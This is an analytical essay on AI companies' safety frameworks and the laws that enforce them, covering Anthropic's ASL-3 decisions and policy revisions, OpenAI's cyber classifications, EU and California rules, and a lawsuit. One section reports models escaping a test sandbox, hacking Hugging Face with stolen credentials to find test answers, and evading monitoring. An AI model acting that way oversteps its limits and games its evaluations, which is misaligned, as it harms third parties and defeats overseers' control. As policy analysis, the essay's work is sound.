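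Anthropic also relied on evidence with no pass mark. Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte spent three days testing the models and found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk at some steps towards a weapon, though it still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers reported that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tried.

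The team that ran the tests wrote a report, a second internal team criticised it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) made the final decision. They concluded that they could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic called the safeguards "precautionary" and "provisional", and explained in its announcement that its policy allows it to apply a higher standard when it is not sure a model needs one.

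The step was less voluntary than that description suggests. Once the two executives accepted that they could not make the affirmative case required since version 2.0, the policy required the safeguards. They had discretion only over whether the evidence was good enough, and they could have cited the acceptable result in the planning trial to conclude that it was.

Anthropic also had a reason beyond the test results. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after releasing the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protections, whether or not it had found them necessary. It wanted to practise using them before it had to. This was sensible preparation, but it makes the case weaker evidence of how Anthropic would respond to an unwelcome surprise shortly before a release.

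The same two executives also used their judgment to clear Sonnet 4, a decision that attracted less attention. Sonnet 4 scored between the two lines on both virology tasks, where Anthropic's own rule called for additional evaluation. Participants in the planning trial had used an earlier version of the model that was "likely less capable" than the final one. Anthropic planned further testing but did not expect it to change the result, and it released the model with the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards. Deloitte's finding that Sonnet 4 was similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4 supported this decision. Still, in the same document, Anthropic responded to doubt about Opus 4 by adding safeguards.

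For Opus 4, Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and the model's answers and block those related to biological weapons. It also offered rewards to people who reported ways round these defences, and introduced more than 100 security controls. It reserved the right to return to ASL-2 if later tests cleared the model. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post critical of the launch, was confused about how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic merely treated as if it had. The main practical difference is that Anthropic can reverse a provisional classification without admitting that an earlier finding was wrong. It has not used this option to lower its standards in general, and it promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections.

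Anthropic published most of the scores and thresholds but withheld some as too sensitive. It shared its complete assessment on these weapons with its outside testers, and promised government AI institutes in the US and the UK a lightly redacted copy of its capabilities report. Ho and Berg of the research institute Epoch AI still had to ask, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, how exactly Anthropic had reached its conclusion. There is no published formula for turning an acceptable trial result, a high virology score and a specialist's concerns into a decision.

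### The footnote that changed eight days earlier

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic amended the security standard the model would have to meet. That standard, ASL-3, is meant to stop most attackers from stealing a model's files. Before the amendment, a footnote explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. The amended version, 2.2, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so the standard no longer covered a skilled employee acting alone.

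The critical reading is that Anthropic relaxed the standard because it could not meet it in time. The dates are consistent with this, and when it announced the safeguards, the company listed defences against "more sophisticated insider threats" among the things it still had to improve.

Anthropic describes the amendment as a minor revision in its log of policy updates and refers readers to the policy's changelog for details. The activation report gives some support to that description. Anthropic designed ASL-3 mainly to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and other attackers without a state's resources, and a sophisticated insider may be as hard to stop as the state attackers that ASL-3 was never meant to cover. Anthropic also kept some protection against its own staff. The standard still covered "basic" insiders, and anyone who wanted access to the model's files needed a physical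 security key, a written justification and a second person's approval.

But if Anthropic already met the old wording, it did not need to change it that week. If it did not, the change was important for this release, even if the edit looked small. The old wording may have been too vague to tell, which would make a clarification reasonable, but Anthropic could have published an assessment of its security under both versions. Anthropic also met some other requirements only narrowly. The standard expected 5 to 10 per cent of employees to work on security, and Anthropic reported 5.2 per cent, including staff in "security-adjacent" roles.

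Amending a rule is a form of discretion, and it can be more powerful than an override. An executive who overrides a standard for one model leaves the standard in place, so anyone can see the gap between what it required and what the company did. An amendment removes that gap and also loosens the rule for every later model. Anthropic could instead have used the policy's provision for interim measures, but it would then have had to show that they gave the same level of assurance, which changing the footnote did not require.

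Anthropic published the new version with the changes marked, so the charge that it acted "quietly" is only partly fair. But readers could not tell from the two texts whether Anthropic would have met the old standard.

### ChatGPT agent and the problem of small steps

OpenAI faced a similar doubt about biology two months later. ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025, could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI treated the model as High in biology and chemistry although the company had no "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

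The results were close to those of earlier models. On questions about correcting faulty laboratory procedures, the agent did better than any previous OpenAI model but worse than the typical expert, who scored 42 per cent. On virology troubleshooting it did no better than its predecessors, all of which had beaten the average human score. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature. It answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could save trained researchers days of work, but they also found mistakes that could delay a semi-experienced attacker by months.

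OpenAI argued that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and that a series of seemingly minor improvements could together take a model over the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 100 on some scale and successive models reach 91, 95, 99 and 102. If the tests are accurate only to within 5 points, no single comparison will show when a model crossed. Anthropic had recognised the same problem in its system card for Opus 4, where it declined to treat one biology test as strong reassurance because comparing each model only with the last can hide a gradual rise in capability.

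AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a review by a website that tracks how AI companies handle safety, concluded that the agent performed much like o3. This finding suggests that OpenAI chose when to apply the High safeguards largely by judgment and could have defended an earlier date about as well. It does not show that OpenAI was too cautious, because o3 might have deserved the same safeguards.

One trial provides only weak evidence that the precaution was unnecessary. OpenAI gave quizzes on making anthrax and the poison abrin to people with science backgrounds outside biology. On abrin they averaged 50.5 per cent with the agent and 44.7 per cent without it, and on anthrax the agent made almost no difference. But they used a pre-release version of the public product, which was designed to refuse or block dangerous requests, so their scores are a poor measure of what the underlying model could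 do. OpenAI had also designed the trial to detect only a large effect.

OpenAI trained the agent to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, monitored all of its traffic, and banned users who tried to get such help. The UK's AI Security Institute found seven general ways round the protections in early versions, and OpenAI fixed them before release. OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak said in Fortune (2025) that releasing the model without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, presented the decision as an example for other developers to follow. OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking, one of its next models, the same way.

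The public learned less about who had made the decision. In explaining the classification, OpenAI wrote only that "we have decided" and did not describe what the SAG recommended or whether anyone disagreed. Models classified as High also need stronger security, and *ChatGPT Agent* objected that OpenAI had not made clear whether it claimed to meet that standard. The review added that the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly have disproved such a claim.

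### Which decisions the public hears about

The Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent decisions show that companies sometimes use their judgment to add caution without proof of danger, which is evidence against the view that these clauses serve only to excuse releases. The two decisions don't show how often this happens, because companies choose which decisions to explain and have good reason to publicise the careful ones.

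Suppose developers face 20 doubtful decisions, adding safeguards in 10 and carrying on without them in the other 10. They announce all 10 cautious decisions. Only one of the others becomes known, because users notice a problem, as they did with GPT-4o. The public then knows of 11 cases, 10 of them reassuring, although the companies were cautious only half the time.

Detailed system cards reduce this problem a little. A reader can find the decision to clear Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's card without an announcement pointing to it. But the cards have gaps. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised Anthropic's 150 pages on a later model, though he complained that in several places the company still described a test without giving its result.

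The cases also give little evidence of how much caution the companies would accept if it meant a greater sacrifice. In both, the company added safeguards and released the model. Filters and monitoring use computing power and block some legitimate requests, but that is a much smaller loss than giving up a product. If a company shelves a model because its testers are worried, it may never publish a system card for it, so outsiders may be as unlikely to learn about some of the most cautious decisions as about the most careless ones.

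### Asking the staff

Anthropic's doubts about biological risk led it to adopt stronger safeguards. It also became less and less certain that its models were below the threshold for automated AI research, but it continued to find that they were.

The threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. A model that crossed it would need ASL-3 security. Anthropic would also have to write an affirmative case identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own aims and explaining how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. Anthropic later replaced this threshold with a test of whether models could substitute for its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

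The finding for Opus 4 was fairly easy because the model scored 0.355 on a set of research tasks where any score below 0.6 ruled out the ability. In a supplementary survey, four researchers each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own work, and none thought it could replace a junior colleague.

By November 2025 the tests no longer settled whether a model had crossed a threshold. The blogger dave-engineer (2025) quotes Anthropic's determination that Claude Opus 4.5 had crossed neither AI R&D-4 nor the next threshold for weapons, and notes that the company relied on expert judgment and internal surveys because benchmarks alone could not rule out that it had. He drily hopes that shareholders did not apply too much pressure.

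Anthropic reached the same finding on automated research for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It acknowledged that ruling out the threshold was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Most of its automated tests were no longer useful because the models did too well on them, so the finding rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined that survey. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could take over an entry-level researcher's job within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Eleven people chose the lowest answer, "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. The other five gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or, on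 reflection, become more pessimistic about the model's abilities.

METR found several faults in this method:

- The lowest answer covered everything from 0 to 50 per cent. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40 per cent chance that the model could do the job, the survey would have recorded a unanimous "Unlikely".
- The survey's title and opening told employees that Anthropic would use it to decide on the threshold, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see".
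- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. Some of the other 11 may have misread the question too, but nobody checked, so the procedure could correct mistakes only in the direction that cleared the model.
- METR's own experiments with software developers had made it doubt that people can judge accurately how much AI helps them.

METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic could still have swayed them unintentionally, because it had told them what the survey was for. They may have guessed which answer the company hoped for, and Lerner and Tetlock's review suggests that such a guess alone can sway people.

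METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this, and relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of science. METR also objected that ruling out full automation was not enough, because a model that ran all the experiments while people chose the direction might still speed up AI progress enormously.

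The decision on Opus 4 also depended on whether Anthropic could make its affirmative case. In May 2025, its executives decided that a trial result on the acceptable side of the line was not good enough. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that it could still rule the threshold out, even though almost a third of the first answers in a survey pointed the other way. Both conclusions may have been correct, but the policy did not specify how strong the evidence had to be, so Anthropic could apply different standards.

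Besides the survey, Anthropic wrote a *sabotage risk report* for Opus 4.6. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised to write one for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report on 10 February 2026 with some passages redacted, though METR was allowed to read them. If Anthropic had found that the model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, it would have had to make an affirmative case about much the same danger. It therefore did much of that work while maintaining that the model was below the threshold. This is a reasonable way to handle a doubtful case, because less depends on a yes-or-no answer that nobody can give with confidence. But Anthropic did the work because it had promised to, without accepting that its policy required it.

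Through its access to unpublished material, METR also found a weakness in how Anthropic had described the survey. Anthropic had written that "none of the participants" believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but METR learned from its correspondence with the company that one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. The other fifteen participants put the chance that the model met the threshold below 50 per cent. METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement. Under the terms of this early review, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it allowed METR to publish without redactions.

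## 2025 and 2026: laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

Until 2025, a company that ignored its own safety framework risked little more than bad publicity. The European Union and California have since attached legal duties to these frameworks. Each company still writes its own framework, including the capability thresholds, but the law requires the company to follow it and to show officials some of its reasoning.

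### The European duty to look beyond the list

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry *systemic risk*, which in practice means the most capable models on the European market. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed way to meet those duties. The European Commission calls the Code voluntary. A company may decline to sign it, as Meta did, but must then show in another way that it complies with the Act. From August 2026, the Act lets the Commission fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

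Every signatory has to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others by listing possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and then deciding which are systemic. The list draws on what the signatory knows about the model, similar models and past incidents.

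This catch-all clause is stronger than those in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's 2025 frameworks, because any systemic risk a company finds goes through the same process as the four listed risks and can delay a release. Its weakness is that it covers only systemic risks. If a company's testers noticed that a model flattered unhappy users, the company would have to consider the risk to public mental health, but it could decide that the risk was too small or too local to count as systemic and would then have no further duty under the clause.

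The Code also has rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The company sets and justifies its own criteria, and may go ahead only if it finds that the model meets them. For the four listed risks, the criteria must include measurable levels of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached. For a risk that the company found itself, it may use other criteria if measurable levels do not suit. A danger that nobody can measure therefore stays on the list and the company has to judge it another way, whereas such a danger drops off the main list in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

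The company must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and weaknesses in its safeguards. The Code does not say how large the margin should be, so much of the decision still depends on judgment.

The company has to record that judgment in a Model Report, explaining why the risks are acceptable, how it reached its decision, and which foreseeable conditions would undermine its reasoning. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, should have the report by the time the model goes on the market. The public gets only a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Officials can therefore read and question the full argument for a release, but they do not approve releases in advance.

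Signatories must normally bring in independent outside evaluators too. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an online encyclopedia entry, describes exemptions for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator or that show their model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The second exemption relies partly on benchmark scores. If a new model matched its predecessor's scores but could also spot laboratory mistakes, an ability the benchmarks did not test, the exemption might remove the evaluators most likely to notice that ability.

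### What California requires

California was the first American state to pass a law specifically on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main provision, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires every large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risk.

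The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the risks from models that only its staff use. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them. A company could choose a very high threshold and still comply, as long as it described the threshold and kept to it.

SB 53 also has no equivalent of the European duty to search for unlisted risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without real human oversight, or a model that escapes control. A model's persuasiveness alone would not meet this definition.

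Companies may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their frameworks. An exception protects statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exception covers only statements, so the text gives no such defence to a company that fails to follow its framework because it sincerely misread it, although a court would first have to decide what the framework required.

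The company can also change the framework. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and its justification within 30 days. When it redacts a published document, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. These rules require a company to record its reasons for some decisions, but they do not stop it from loosening a commitment shortly before it would have mattered.

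| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks beyond the list | The company must look for them | No duty to look |
| Who decides whether a risk is acceptable | The company, by criteria it must justify | The company, under its own framework |
| What officials receive | The framework and a full Model Report | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents |
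| What the public receives | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | The framework and summaries of assessments, with redactions |
| Largest fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

New York's legislature took a different approach in June 2025, when it passed the RAISE Act. The act would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a court would have had to decide what was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's law. The agreed version dropped the ban and instead requires large developers to publish and follow a framework and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act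 takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Why a vague promise is safer to make

Suppose one company promises to test its models every three months, another promises to test them "at appropriate intervals", and both let three months and three days pass between tests. The first company has broken its framework, and anyone who knows the two test dates can prove it. The second has probably not broken its own, even though its models are no safer.

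Suppose that each company falls short of what it intended in one release out of ten, and that a regulator could prove 90 per cent of these failures if the company's promise is precise but only 10 per cent if it is vague. If each proven failure brings a $1 million fine, the company with the precise promise can expect to pay $90,000 per release and the other company $10,000. The first company's lawyers therefore have a reason to remove the details that let outsiders check what it does.

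Both sums are trivial for a company that earns billions, so the fine probably has little influence on how the company words its framework. A public finding that it broke the law would hurt the company more. Vague wording is also risky, because a judge may end up deciding what "appropriate" means. In Europe, the requirement for measurable levels limits how vague a company can be about the four listed risks.

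The move towards judgment began before these laws. Anthropic replaced most of its numbers in October 2024, and OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, months before California's governor signed SB 53. The laws gave companies another reason to continue.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous table

A dispute over one such clause began five weeks after SB 53 took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model was the company's first to pass the indicators on all three of its cybersecurity tests, which used hacking puzzles, vulnerable web applications and a simulated computer network. OpenAI treated the model as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached the High threshold, though it did not think the scores proved this.

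OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against misalignment when the company internally uses a model rated High in cybersecurity on a large scale. The framework lists risks and safeguards in separate columns of a table, and only the risks column mentions autonomy. According to that column, a model able to get past sandboxes and monitoring could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction), compromise OpenAI's control over every other risk.

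The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the model without the required safeguards. As Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, the company replied that it was confident it had complied. OpenAI had already written in the system card that the clause's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy.

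The table gives OpenAI some support. The column heading describes the safeguards as "risk-specific", and the only risk in the row that involves a misaligned model is the one that mentions autonomy. If a model cannot act alone for long, that risk may not arise, and the safeguard would then be unnecessary.

The Midas Project's reading is closer to the wording of the requirement. OpenAI attached one condition to the safeguard, large-scale internal deployment, and could easily have added another. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. However, the anonymous review of the framework from April 2025 had found this point unclear, so OpenAI did not simply invent the ambiguity as an excuse after the release. That also means the company had ten months to fix the wording.

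A more serious problem for OpenAI is its admission in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies, which its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), then confirmed. On OpenAI's reading, therefore, a firm safeguard depends on an ability that the company could not measure well. OpenAI also applied two standards of proof in the system card. It assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule this out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it.

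The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the model before release and seen it produce new results after tens of hours of analysis. This is relevant to how long the model could stay on task, though it is not the same as carrying out a cyberattack alone. The Midas Project also argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

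If the duty did apply, OpenAI would have had trouble showing that it had complied. The company had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but only after the fact. It acknowledged that this monitoring would not have been adequate for the formal safeguards report the framework requires. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* also contrasts the card's introduction, where OpenAI says it is activating "the associated safeguards", with the admission near the end. A reader who stopped at the introduction could easily have concluded that every safeguard for a High model was in place.

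SB 53's good-faith exception could protect OpenAI's statements about its compliance if its reading of the clause was reasonable, but not a failure to apply a safeguard that its framework required. If OpenAI's note in the system card only explained what the clause had always meant, OpenAI had nothing to amend. But adding a condition was arguably a material change, which the law requires OpenAI to publish and justify in a new version of the framework. A company can sometimes change how its framework applies by interpreting it, without formally amending it.

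The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No official finding on the allegation is publicly known, and no court has accepted or rejected OpenAI's reading.

### Separate documents for the law

On 28 May 2026, less than four months after that dispute began, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the European Code. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements".

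The new document shows that law can add to the risks a company lists. Its four systemic risks are the same as the European Code's, which is probably why harmful manipulation is back on the list a year after OpenAI dropped persuasion. Its threshold for harm closely follows California's.

The arrangement also makes it less clear which promises have legal force. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its "frontier AI framework". If that term now means only the governance framework, breaking a promise made only in the Preparedness Framework might not violate that duty. In February, Nolan called OpenAI's safety commitments legally binding under California law, but in July, in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026), she described the older Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment. No court has decided the question, and the ban on misleading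 statements about catastrophic risk applies whichever document a company is discussing.

Anthropic similarly separates its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls voluntary, from its legal compliance frameworks. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, with examples such as threats to human existence. SB 53 defines the term by specific numbers, and Anthropic addresses that definition in "separate compliance frameworks". However, the company says the policy may also serve some regulatory requirements.

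Both companies may have had practical reasons for separating the documents. A threshold of 50 deaths and a threat to human existence call for different plans, and one document covering both could become unreadable. Separation may also protect ambitious promises, since a company may promise more in a document that its lawyers do not have to defend in court. But those promises would then lack the legal backing that SB 53 seemed to give them. Neither company has said it wanted to avoid liability, and the documents alone cannot show whether that played a part.

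### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To measure this accurately, it switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. It confined them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, might hold the answers to the test, and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own experiment. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity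 failures* (2026), about 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days and reached five customer datasets.

Some safety specialists thought the models had crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold, at which it had promised to halt development. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that a plain reading supported this, but he saw room for dispute because the threshold mentions unknown flaws "of all severity levels". That phrase appears in only one of the threshold's two criteria, either of which is enough. Under the other, a model is Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. This second criterion fits the break-in better, though its terms "novel" and "hardened" leave much open to dispute. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold at the time.

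The break-in also changed the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex. More capable models carried out the attack, so it does not prove that the February model could act alone for long. But these models had worked independently for days, so they seemed to meet the condition that OpenAI had read into its clause. Johnston asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI might reply that a test is not a "large-scale internal deployment", and the framework does not define that phrase in the table either.

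SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. KQED concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face breach, because nobody had died or been injured, the damage was not catastrophic, and the law excludes some behaviour during safety evaluations. That exclusion covers models that deceive their developer in a test designed to bring out such deception, and lawyers could dispute whether a hacking test qualifies. The incident came to light outside the state's new reporting system, when Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later.

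### California goes to court

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month, and sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company had missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents were escaping, and that it broke its own internal policies. The case does not depend on whether OpenAI followed the right clause.

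Bonta's suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Although the suit emphasizes foreseeable harm, it is not a negligence case. Florida did plead negligence when it sued OpenAI in June, as PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports, but that suit concerns ChatGPT and predates the break-in.

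Following a framework would probably be only a partial defense to either kind of claim. American courts have long held that keeping to an industry's usual practice does not prove reasonable care. In a well-known 1932 case, a court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for losing barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied them. A company's own policy is weaker evidence of reasonable care than an industry's custom, because the company wrote it alone. The policy could still be evidence that OpenAI had thought about the danger and taken precautions or, if Bonta is right that the company broke it, that OpenAI knew what precautions were needed.

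*California SB 53* (2025), which requires companies to publish frameworks, states that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. The legislators therefore did not think that publishing and following a framework was all that safety required.

A deception claim, by contrast, depends on what OpenAI led people to believe, and precise assurances about monitoring and secure sandboxes are easier to disprove than general ones. Bonta alleges that the company promised robust monitoring and did not provide it. If he wins on this claim, other companies may monitor their models better or promise less.

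The investigation has already produced information that the reporting rules did not. Xinhua, citing the complaint, reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents in testing, but acknowledged more than 80 to the state. Bonta says the company still refused to give details of all the incidents and answered his subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages. These are the state's allegations. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reported that OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press the company had worked constructively with the Attorney General's office and had published detailed technical and independent reports.

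He also objected that the suit singled OpenAI out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Four nonprofits have sued more of the industry. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in the same court that month, names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies as well as OpenAI. It lists incidents such as a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police. A danger common to the whole industry is also easier to foresee, so his objection may not help OpenAI much on the question of foreseeability.

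Bonta is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities he has sued. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be only $400,000, but the court could count violations in other ways, such as by the number of customers misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices, and he wants a court order requiring it to stop them and remove the danger. Under such an order, a judge could partly decide which safeguards are adequate. In early December 2026 the case was still at its opening stage, with no known ruling on any claim.

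## February to August 2026: Anthropic turns to published risk reports

On 24 February 2026, two weeks after announcing that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, Anthropic replaced the policy that contained the threshold. The old policy committed Anthropic to having stronger safeguards ready before its models became more dangerous. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops most of those commitments and instead requires the company to publish a *Risk Report* every three to six months, assessing the overall danger from its models and explaining why it thinks their benefits justify the risk.

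Version 3 covers four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, new kinds of such weapons, misaligned AI systems in positions where they could do great damage, and the automation of research. For each, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do whatever its rivals do and, separately, what it recommends for the whole industry. It recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their models are safe, whereas earlier versions listed controls. Anthropic had found such lists "overly rigid" for models that did not exist yet.

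Anthropic's plan for known kinds of weapons nearly matches what it recommends for all developers, because the ASL-3 safeguards it introduced with Claude Opus 4 are already in place. The plan and the recommendations differ most on automated research. Anthropic recommends that every developer protect its model files against state-backed thieves and adopt controls that restrict even the developer's chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep central logs of its AI development, test its models' behaviour systematically and get better at finding ways around its safeguards. It says it cannot commit to the full recommendations alone.

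A strong argument resembles the affirmative case in version 2.0. If Anthropic could not make that case, version 2.0 required stronger safeguards, whereas version 3 requires a delay only in certain competitive situations if Anthropic cannot make a strong argument. Anthropic accepts that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument. It would like independent bodies to decide, but none yet has that authority.

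Anthropic revised the new policy four times in less than five months.

| Version | Effective in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | Separates company plans from industry recommendations; requires Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals |
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarifies the automated-research threshold; says Anthropic may pause even when no commitment requires it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
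| 3.3 | 26 May | Rewrites the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Revises the automated-research threshold again; requires Anthropic to disclose that it has redacted a public report |

### Why Anthropic gave up its promises

Anthropic had found its thresholds harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials end. Anthropic had hoped to persuade governments and other companies to act when a model crossed a threshold, but it had only a weak case with findings this uncertain.

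Anthropic also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" and the difficulty of meeting later requirements alone. It cited a report in which RAND judged that a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

The ambiguity does little to justify dropping the promises, since Anthropic had responded to the same kind of doubt about Opus 4 by adding safeguards. Competition is a better reason. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

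Whether that is right depends on how much Anthropic's presence at the frontier reduces the risk from other developers. Suppose four other developers each add 1 percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe and Anthropic adds half a point. A pause by Anthropic would remove its half point. If the pause also increased the risk from each of the others by a fraction x, that would add 4x points, so total risk would rise only if x were greater than 12.5 per cent. Nobody has measured x, and a company that wants to keep building models has a reason to choose a high estimate. x could even be negative if a pause alarmed governments into acting.

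### From a promise to an aspiration

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, give a mixed verdict on the rewrite. They write for GovAI, a research institute, but express their own views. Their first reaction was rather negative because Anthropic no longer implied that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. They thought this made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks.

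They became more positive on closer study. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and since version 2.0 a footnote had let it lower its safeguards if a rival did not match them. Anthropic also kept all its existing protections. In their view, the company could have kept its promise to pause and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They preferred the last option as more honest. Using the exception would also have tempted Anthropic to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot.

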